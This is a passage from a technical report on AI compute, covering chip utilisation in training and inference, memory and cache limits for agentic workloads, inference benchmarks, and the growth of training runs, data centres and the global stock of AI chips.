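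### Utilisation in large training runs

Utilisation normally counts only the arithmetic the model requires. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and this repeated work doesn't count.

The table compares five training runs or phases with dense ratings. The Llama and DeepSeek rows use figures that Meta and DeepSeek published in 2024.

| Training run | Chips and precision | Achieved per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Share of dense rating |
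|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, main phase | 16,384 H100s, BF16 | 400 | 41% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1,024 H100s, BF16 | About 405 | 41% |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters, first phase | 16-bit | 325 | 33% of an H100's |
| Apertus 1.5, long-text phase | 16-bit | 166 | 17% of an H100's |
| DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active parameters | 2,048 H800s, mostly FP8 | About 343 | 17% |

For DeepSeek-V3, the 6N rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 14.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek reported 2.66 million H800 chip-hours for this phase, which works out to 343 teraFLOP/s per chip. That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit rating and slower than Llama's 16-bit run, although the 8-bit rating is twice as high. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has slower links between chips, and mixture-of-experts models need a lot of communication.

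Utilisation will probably fall as developers move to lower-precision formats. A Rubin chip that did 15% of its arithmetic in BF16 and the rest in NVFP4 could reach at most 46% of its dense 4-bit rating, even with no other losses. If other losses removed 60% of that speed, as they do in many 16-bit runs, utilisation would be under 20%. Training would still be much faster than in BF16, but a forecaster who multiplied the 4-bit rating by the usual 40% would overestimate the training speed by a factor of two.

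### Communication, idle stages and failures

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide it up. When they split each layer across several chips, those chips have to exchange partial results in every layer. Groups of chips that train on different data also have to combine their gradients after every step. Chips can do some of this communication while they calculate, but they have to wait for the rest.

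Developers also split a model by depth, so that one group of chips holds the first layers and the next group holds the layers after them. The later groups have nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the earlier ones wait at the end. To shorten the waits, developers divide each batch of training data into m micro-batches and feed them through the p stages one after another. With the simplest schedule, the idle share of time is

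**idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)**

With 16 pipeline stages and 16 micro-batches, the chips are idle 48% of the time. With 64 micro-batches, this falls to 19%, and better schedules reduce it further.

High utilisation is harder to sustain with more chips. If a developer doubles the number of chips but keeps the total batch the same, each group of chips gets less data and therefore fewer micro-batches. Meta's utilisation fell from 43% on 8,192 H100s to 41% on 16,384, which Meta attributed to the smaller batch per group. Developers can enlarge the total batch, but beyond some size each additional token in a batch improves the model less.

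Failures stop training altogether. During 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Frequent saves and automatic restarts still kept effective training time above 90%. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on ten times as many GPUs would be interrupted about every 19 minutes. Olmo 3's training run lost about a fifth of its elapsed time on a far smaller cluster, so careful operation seems to matter at least as much as cluster size.

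### The roofline model

Each chip also has to move numbers between its memory and its multipliers. The roofline model estimates which of the two limits its speed:

**attainable speed = the smaller of rated speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves. Dividing a chip's rated speed by its memory bandwidth gives the operations per byte a program needs to keep the chip's multipliers busy. For Rubin in BF16, that is (4 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (19.2 × 10¹²), or about 208. The table's bandwidths for the H100 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the GB300's comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

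| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Operations per byte, 16-bit dense | 8-bit dense | 4-bit dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 | – |
| B200 | 8 | 281 | 563 | 1,125 |
| GB300 | 8 | 313 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 208 | 911 | 1,823 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin needs fewer operations per byte of memory traffic than an H100 to reach its rated speed, but in NVFP4 it needs almost nine times as many as it does in BF16.

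Training consists largely of multiplying large matrices, which reuses each number many times. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. In BF16 the chip must move at least 6n² bytes (two inputs and one output at two bytes per number), so it does n/3 operations per byte. For n = 2,048 that is 683, well above the 208 Rubin needs to reach its BF16 rating. With NVFP4 inputs and a BF16 output, the same multiplication does about 1,310 operations per byte. Rubin needs 1,823 to reach its dense 4-bit rating, so it can reach at most 72% of that rating.

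The simple steps between the multiplications use a much smaller share of the rated speed. Adding two BF16 arrays moves six bytes for every operation, which limits Rubin to 3.2 teraFLOP/s, less than 0.1% of its 16-bit rating. These steps involve little arithmetic but still take time, which developers reduce by combining several steps so that intermediate results stay on the chip.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

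Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight for thousands of tokens after fetching it from memory. Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this stage runs. In decoding, the model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For a single user, the chip must fetch every active weight from memory to produce each token.

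In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a server with eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second from memory, and GLM-5 needs about 21 gigabytes of active weights per token in NVFP4. Dividing the bandwidth by the weights read per token gives a ceiling of 3,047 tokens per second for one user. At 4.5 bits per weight, 21 gigabytes holds about 37 billion parameters, which require about 75 billion FLOP per token. Even at that ceiling, the server would use only 0.3% of its dense 4-bit rating.

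Shorter formats still help because they move fewer bytes. With all the weights in BF16, the same model would have to move about 75 gigabytes per token, and the ceiling would drop to about 860 tokens per second. The ceiling with NVFP4 is 3.6 times as high, and none of that gain depends on faster multipliers. A chip that stored weights in 4 bits and expanded them to 16 before multiplying would benefit almost as much.

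Batching raises utilisation by serving many users together, so each weight the chip fetches contributes to many answers. With BF16 weights, each parameter takes two bytes and gives two operations per user, so the operations per byte equal the number of users. For a dense model, Rubin's BF16 multipliers need about 208 users at a time. NVFP4 weights give 3.6 operations per byte for each user, and the 4-bit multipliers need about 510 users. Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches because each user activates only a small part of the weights.

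The key-value cache (KV cache) limits batch size. It stores the intermediate results of attention for every earlier token, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. Users in a batch share the model's weights, but each has a separate cache that takes up memory, and the chip must read that cache to generate each of that user's tokens.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates these effects for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The 4-bit weights occupy 500 gigabytes. Reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds, and reading them once per output token takes 868 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. For each request, reading the cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer, and the arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds, mostly for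 the prompt.

Operators can let the multipliers work on new prompts while decoding waits for memory. The time for a batch of B requests is then the longer of the two:

**time in milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5B) and 1.5B**

| Requests in the batch | Time to finish | Output of the rack (tokens per second) | Speed for each user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
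| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 330 |

Up to about 870 requests per batch, memory bandwidth is the limit, and adding requests barely slows the others. Beyond that, arithmetic speed is the limit, and adding requests slows every response without increasing total throughput. With 25,000 tokens of input, this change happens at 130 requests.

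Epoch AI's model initially overestimated speed fivefold on average across 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, though by less at high throughput. Epoch AI then fitted the model to these runs. In the best fit, chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with an added delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure also includes the effect of communication between chips.

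The full calculation also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. Each read of the weights then covers more tokens, which raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The corrected estimate for one rack is 400,000 output tokens per second. With input tokens included, at 64 billion FLOP per token, the rack performs about 230 petaFLOP/s, or 32% of its dense 4-bit rating. Inference can therefore use a chip nearly as fully as training does if prompts are fairly short and users don't need very fast answers.

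### Agents and long contexts

AI agents often don't meet those conditions. AgentX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to the firm's *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*.

Most of that input is old, because each request repeats the conversation so far and adds a little. A system that has kept the cache can therefore skip most of prefill. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes cache hit rates above 95%. At 95%, a median request has about 7,100 new input tokens to process. Keeping the cache takes memory, about 35 kilobytes per token in Epoch AI's example, or 5 gigabytes for a median AgentX request. The caches of 100 such requests take up as much memory as all of Kimi K2.6's weights.

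A chip with more memory can therefore do more useful work at the same arithmetic speed. When Quilici and colleagues served DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight-chip servers, the B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of cache and the B200s for 22 million. The B300s had 91% of the input cached in their own memory while running 384 sessions, whereas the B200s had 73% while running 196 and fetched nearly 20% more from the server's slower CPU memory.

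The benefit can be larger than any difference on the specification sheet. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two racks with the same memory bandwidth and the same links. The GB300 has 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed, but it produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens per chip when both racks gave each user 27 tokens per second. The extra memory made it possible to divide the model across chips in a more efficient way that did not fit on the GB200.

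Inference throughput also depends on the links between chips. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU comparison*, B300s were linked in servers of eight and GB300s, which use the same silicon, in racks of 72. The rack delivered 2.1 times as many tokens per chip at the slowest of three speeds per user, 3.6 times as many at the middle speed, and the same number at the fastest. A single number for "inference performance" therefore means little without the speed each user receives.

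### Epoch AI's inference index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of chips' inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index models how many agentic workloads from a fixed set each chip could serve and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 by this measure, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. A GB300 in a rack of 72 scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300 in a server of eight.

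A factor of 25 is plausible even though the GB300 has only 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 3.5 times its memory, because the space left after loading a model differs far more. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes between them, and Kimi K2.6's weights leave 140 gigabytes free, or 17.5 per chip. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes, and the same weights leave about 270 gigabytes per chip, 15 times as much. At 5 gigabytes per request, the eight H100s can hold 28 median AgentX requests at a time, and the rack can hold about 3,900. The H100s also benefit much less from batching because they hold so few requests at once.

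In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's data on all the chips sold up to mid-2026 and calculated that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. Newer chips account for most of the difference. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

One reason to expect that is that replacing an old kind of chip with a better one speeds up growth greatly at first, but much less once the new kind dominates. If a world with a million H100s increased its total 8-bit compute 2.6-fold every year by adding only GB300s, its inference capacity would rise 17-fold in the first year, because almost all of it would then come from the new chips. Capacity would rise 3.4-fold in the second year and 2.8-fold in the third, approaching the growth rate of compute.

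Rubin may start another such transition. But extending 4.6× a year for a decade would give a factor of 4.2 million, compared with 14,000 at 2.6×, and that 300-fold difference would rest on one year of data. The index is also a model rather than a measurement, and its ratios would change with a different mix of workloads.

### What measured benchmarks add

Independent tests confirm that newer chips improve on older ones at running agents by much more than their rated FLOP/s imply, but the size of the gain varies widely. Quilici and colleagues found that B300s using 4-bit arithmetic gave 12 times the performance per dollar of H100s on Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters. But on DeepSeek V4 Pro, B300s and B200s had similar performance per dollar over much of the range, even though the B300's dense 4-bit rating is 50% higher.

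Software also affects AgentX results. AMD's MI355X has 1.5 times the memory of a B200, yet NVIDIA's chips ran Qwen3.5 more than 20 times as fast at 90 tokens per second per user when both used the open-source program SGLang. With AMD's own software, the MI355X beat some NVIDIA systems per dollar on other models. On unchanged hardware, moving part of the cache to the server's main memory raised the output of DeepSeek V4 by 82% compared with recalculating it, and a separate change to how SGLang schedules prefill and decoding raised output by 141%. The scheduling change also increased the median wait for the first token from 36.5 seconds to 59.

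Storage can have a similar effect. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage vendor WEKA and the cloud company Nebius served 512 coding sessions on eight B300s for eight hours. A shared cache on solid-state drives raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the prefill work repeated processing the server had already done. A simple measure of utilisation would have counted that repeated work as useful.

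Manufacturers prefer to quote the most favourable point on the curve. According to NVIDIA, a Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the AgentX throughput of a GB300 rack per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. Rubin's dense 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth are each only about 2.4 times the GB300's. The throughput ratio is probably so large because the GB300 was close to its maximum speed per user, where it could serve very few users. On the same page, NVIDIA puts the GB300's advantage over the H200 at up to 15-fold for DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80-fold for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even in 4 bits, more than the 1.1 terabytes of memory in a server with eight H200s.

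The industry benchmark MLPerf now includes results at a range of loads. Nexithon Technologies quotes 48,929 tokens per second for a Rubin system handling 1,536 requests at once, or about 32 per user, and 804 tokens per second with five requests, or about 161 per user. At the higher load, a tenth of requests took more than nine seconds to return a first token, which would be acceptable for overnight work but poor for a chatbot.

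Other benchmarks set a minimum standard of service and count how many agents a system can support. AA-AgentPerf, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports agents per megawatt. In the first results, which NVIDIA published, each GB300 chip supported 57.5 agents and each H200 supported 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The GB300 supported 41 times as many agents per chip, but about 20 times as many per megawatt. The TEAS benchmark, from university researchers, names no winner because "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same", according to EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026).

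### Token supply and demand

Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 also estimates what the world's chips can produce. The GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of global computing power, could together generate the following.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
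| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

Input length accounts for the entire 40-fold range. Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn, so the last row includes no reuse of earlier caches. For coding agents, which reuse most of their input, capacity could be several times higher if the caches fit in memory.

Demand is harder to measure. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens per second, perhaps 130 million of them output tokens. The research firm Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at roughly 5 billion per second, counting both input and output. Both totals had grown about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second.

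Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year. If supply started at five times demand and demand kept growing tenfold a year, demand would catch up in 18 months. It would take about two years if supply grew at the 4.6-fold rate from Li's later analysis. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, the upper estimate of demand already exceeded supply.

These comparisons are rough. Providers serve many of today's tokens with models much smaller than Kimi K2.6, and demand depends on price. Tenfold growth in token use also can't outpace supply for long. Prices would rise and some users would switch to smaller models, as Epoch AI expects.

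Use per person still seems to be increasing quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, describes recent growth among OpenAI's own researchers. They have unusual access to compute, so their use is better evidence of what heavy users want than of the whole market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price of AI at a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%, but the price per completed task stopped falling. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, increased token use faster than token prices fell.

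### The split between training and inference

There is little public evidence on how compute divides between training and inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on inference. The final training runs of released models accounted for only a minority of the $5 billion, and most of the rest paid for experiments and other research. This estimate covers only one company two years ago, and spending has grown greatly since. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

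Token counts give a rough estimate of how much of the world's AI computing capacity goes to inference for users. If a model the size of Kimi K2.6 processed all of Exponential View's 5 billion tokens per second, it would need 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. The yearly total is 20 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, but the rate is only about 1% of the 30 zettaFLOP/s (8-bit, dense) at which the world's AI chips were rated around the start of 2026. Even at 10% utilisation, inference for users would have occupied about a tenth of those chips.

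The result is sensitive to the assumed model size, and the largest commercial models probably activate more parameters. Still, like the OpenAI figures, it suggests that research and training used most of the leading developers' chips until recently. It is unclear whether that is still true in late 2026, because the use of agents has grown so fast.

Training also increasingly includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and then learns from the successful ones. Developers count generating these attempts as training, but it runs on the hardware like inference and depends on memory bandwidth and caches in the same way. As developers do more reinforcement learning, a smaller share of training will reach the 40% utilisation of the runs in the first table.

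### Why a forecast of inference in FLOP can miss in either direction

A forecast of useful work based on rated FLOP/s can be far too low. On Epoch AI's index, a stock of H100s and a stock of GB300s with the same total 8-bit rating differ tenfold in capacity, and better software can double the output of either. Such a forecast can also be too high, because doubling a chip's 4-bit rating without adding memory or bandwidth does little for a single user's decoding speed. In parts of the AgentX results, B300s gave about the same performance per dollar as B200s.

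Converting tokens into FLOP introduces its own errors. If 95% of a median AgentX request's input is cached, counting 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token gives about 19 times the arithmetic its weight multiplications actually need. The same rule also omits the arithmetic for attention, which is an error in the opposite direction. A forecast based on the number of tasks would miss the extra tokens that reasoning models use for each task.

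A forecast is more useful if it specifies the model, the context length and the speed each user receives, and accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which they consider the bottleneck in making AI chips. They estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones.

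## How fast training runs, clusters and the world's stock of AI chips have grown

Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, the computing power of the largest data centre a little over threefold, and worldwide sales of AI computing power about 2.5-fold. The largest training runs and data centres can grow faster than sales only while they use a small share of the world's AI chips. The largest known training run probably used a little over 1% of those chips in early 2026, so such growth could continue for several more years but not for ten.

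### Estimating the training trend

Epoch AI's estimate of 5× a year (90% interval 4× to 6×) covers language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out. The trend in these models' training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The choice of models affects the result. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go, because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them would have made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

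In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has since taken the record with about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's data. The table shows four models that held the record when they came out.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since the row above |
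|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | – |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.1× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.1× |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7× |

From GPT-3 to Astra, the record grew by only 3.6× a year, partly because GPT-3 was a high starting point, with nearly three times as much compute as any earlier language model in Epoch AI's list. Astra's figure is also low. If the record had grown 5× a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, more than three times Astra's compute.

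Either growth has slowed or some larger runs are missing from the data, and the public record is too incomplete to tell which. Epoch AI has no compute figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, and Our World in Data notes that many of the missing ones are the newest leading models. The top seven models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and none from Anthropic, one of the world's largest users of AI chips. Data on closed models is limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 5× trend is therefore much better supported for the first half of the decade than for the past 18 months.

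Astra's figure is at least plausible. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI pre-trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In Epoch AI's list of data centres, the only Texan Stargate site with working chips held 250,000 H100e in early 2026, equivalent to 100,000 GB200s (a Blackwell chip). At 40% of their dense 16-bit rating of 2.5 petaFLOP/s each, those chips would take about 109 days to perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI may have based its estimate on the same GPU count, so the list isn't independent confirmation.

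### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

To find out what drove the growth, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the training run for leading models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | About two fifths | 190 |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | About a third | 70 |
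| Faster chips | 1.41× | About a quarter | 31 |

Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly over this period. The rates differ because developers disclose different facts about different models. For the models where all three figures are known, the product grew 4.3× a year.

The split also depends on which models and years are included. Among the five largest models at any time, additional chips account for nearly half of the growth instead of two fifths. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6× a year, probably because NVIDIA introduced tensor cores in 2017.

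Growth in the length of training runs is the part of the trend least able to continue. If a run takes 100 days in 2026 and run length grows by 1.53× a year, the equivalent run in 2036 would take 19 years.

### Why runs longer than about nine months don't pay

A developer planning to release a model on a certain date can start early, with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older technology. If L is the length of the run in years and r is the rate at which chips and methods improve, then

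**result by the release date ∝ L × e^(−rL)**

This is largest when L = 1/r. For a study of run lengths, Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, while hardware price-performance improves by 1.35× a year. Together, these gains multiply to 4.05× a year, so r = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's median estimate is also 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

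| Length of run | Result compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Nine months is a soft limit on the length of a training run. Extending a run from six months to nine adds only about 6% to the result, so a developer can release sooner with little loss. The best length also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. It would be 5.7 months if they improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, and about a year if they improved twofold a year.

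Growing budgets could shorten runs further, since a developer who waits can also afford more chips. If training budgets grow 3.5× a year, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, the same formula gives a run length of 4.5 months. Epoch AI left this effect out of its main estimate because engineers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress. A developer who could also adopt new algorithms mid-run would have less reason to keep runs short.

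Training runs have grown about 1.4× longer each year since 2020, based on 38 models, and on that trend they will reach the limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). The trend implies a length of about seven months in September 2026. If Astra's pre-training took only 109 days, OpenAI could still lengthen its runs about 2.4-fold before reaching the limit.

Once runs stop getting longer, growth of 5× a year falls to about 3.6× (5 ÷ 1.4). Over ten years, compute would grow by a factor of 340,000 instead of 9.8 million. Developers could make up the difference by increasing the number of chips faster, and Epoch AI suggests doing so by building clusters more quickly or spreading a run over several sites. Either approach would use up the world's supply of chips sooner.

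### The largest single sites

The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of data centres. Five companies have held the record in that time. The table lists some of the record holders and the largest site now planned, with speeds in dense 8-bit arithmetic.

| Date | Largest site | H100e | Rated speed (zettaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
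| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 0.6 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 0.9 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 1.5 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million | 3.0 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 7.3 |

From Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, the record rose 15-fold in 26 months, still doubling every seven months. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, it would rise 2.5-fold in 14 months, doubling every 11 months. If the recent pace continued, the largest site in January 2028 would have about 6 million H100e. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, due to reach 3.5 million in November 2027, would mean nearly the same slowdown as Hyperion.

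Plans are stronger evidence of a slowdown here than usual. They are normally weak evidence because the list of future projects is always incomplete, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any site that will overtake Hyperion in January 2028 should already be under construction. Companies can still fill a site faster than outsiders expect. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e in July, and by November its estimate was 1.5 million.

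Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months, which was also fast by historical standards. Over a decade, doubling every nine months multiplies performance by about 10,000. Doubling every seven months would multiply it by about 145,000, and doubling every 11 months by about 1,900.

### Counting the world's AI chips

NVIDIA publishes its revenue but doesn't regularly say how many chips of each model it sells, so Epoch AI estimates unit sales from revenue. In the year to January 2025, NVIDIA earned $102.3 billion from data-centre computing, and Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of such revenue comes from hardware. It splits the hardware revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its average price. For example, $10.6 billion of H100 and H200 sales in the last quarter of 2023, at $25,000 per chip, corresponds to about 422,000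 chips.

Epoch AI then converts each chip model to H100e. Unit sales alone can be misleading. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, NVIDIA sold about 325,000 H20s, a slower chip for the Chinese market, but they count as only 49,000 H100e.

The estimates for Google's chips rely on the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. Epoch AI has mainly indirect evidence for Amazon's chips and considers those estimates the least certain. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span a factor of about two. The database also covers AMD and Huawei but leaves out smaller makers.

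The total includes delivered chips that are not yet running and chips that owners have since retired. While sales grow by 2.5× a year, retirements hardly matter, because chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of all the computing power ever sold. If sales grew by only 1.2× a year for long enough, that share would approach half. A ten-year forecast in which growth slows therefore needs to subtract old chips.

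### Why the growth estimate fell from 3.3× to 2.5× a year

In early 2026 Epoch AI put the growth of "total available computing capacity" at 3.3× a year since 2022. In October its estimate was 2.5× a year since 2024 (Juniewicz and You, 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). The main change was the starting date. The October figure is a trend in the computing power of chips sold each quarter. The earlier figure was also a trend in quarterly sales, although its wording suggests the total stock, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*.

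Starting in 2024 leaves out the surge that followed ChatGPT, which fitting a trend from 2022 would treat as typical. The chips in Epoch AI's list come to about 91,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023, almost six times as many.

Gaps in the early data may also have raised the older estimate. Epoch AI has no figures for Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024, and these companies supplied a quarter of the computing power it lists for the first quarter of that year. Some of that computing power came from new products, but some of the apparent growth may reflect better coverage.

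Other periods and measures give other rates. An older estimate by Epoch AI covers only NVIDIA's chips.

| Chips | Measure | Period | Growth per year | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Total computing power | Since 2019 | 2.3× | 4,100 |
| All major makers | Quarterly sales | Since 2022 | 3.3× | 150,000 |
| All major makers | Quarterly sales | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9,500 |
| All major makers | Total computing power | 2025 | 3× | 59,000 |
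| All major makers | Total computing power | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 14,000 |

The stock can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge. In 2025 new capacity grew 2.7-fold and the stock threefold, because earlier sales had been so small. If sales kept growing 2.5× a year, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate, with three fifths of the world's AI computing power less than a year old.

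The rate could change again soon. Epoch AI finds signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of its quarter in July 2026. Meanwhile, Somala and You (2026) report in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and faster chips account for the rest of the increase.

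Rubin will probably raise the growth rate measured in H100e even if NVIDIA sells no more chips. Replacing each GB300 with one Rubin would multiply the dense 8-bit computing capacity NVIDIA sells, which is the basis of H100e, by 3.5, but the dense 16-bit capacity by only 1.6. The H100e trend over the next two years will therefore include a large gain from how NVIDIA now divides chip area between number formats.

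### When training runs outgrow the supply of chips

If training runs grow by 5× a year and the world's stock of AI chips by 2.5×, the share of the stock that a run uses would double every year. A share of 5% would reach 80% after four years and 100% after 4.3 years.

The doubling assumes that runs stay the same length. While they keep getting longer by 1.4× a year, the computing power behind them needs to grow by only 3.6× a year, so the share rises by 43% a year instead of 100% and would take 8.4 years to go from 5% to 100%. Longer runs have therefore been delaying the point at which the share reaches 100%, but they will stop adding to the delay once runs reach their best length.

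The largest known training run used well below 5% of the world's stock of AI chips. Customers had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, and most of those chips were probably running by the following spring. If Astra used 250,000 H100e, its share was about 1.25%. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in 6.3 years.

But no developer will ever put all the world's chips into one run. If a very successful developer controlled 30% of the world's computing power and used half of that for a single run, the run's share would be 15%, or 12 times Astra's. If the share doubled every year, it would reach that level in 3.6 years. After that, runs could grow only as fast as the stock. Even if the stock kept growing by 2.5× a year throughout, training compute would grow about 110,000-fold over ten years (12 × 9,500), less than an eightieth of the 9.8-million-fold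 increase that growth of 5× a year would give.

### How much of the world's compute the leading laboratories use

The room for growth also depends on how many chips the leading developers already have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five of them had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate of the chips in operation at that time, assuming installation takes three months.

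| Developer | H100e in use (median) | 90% interval | Share of working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38% |

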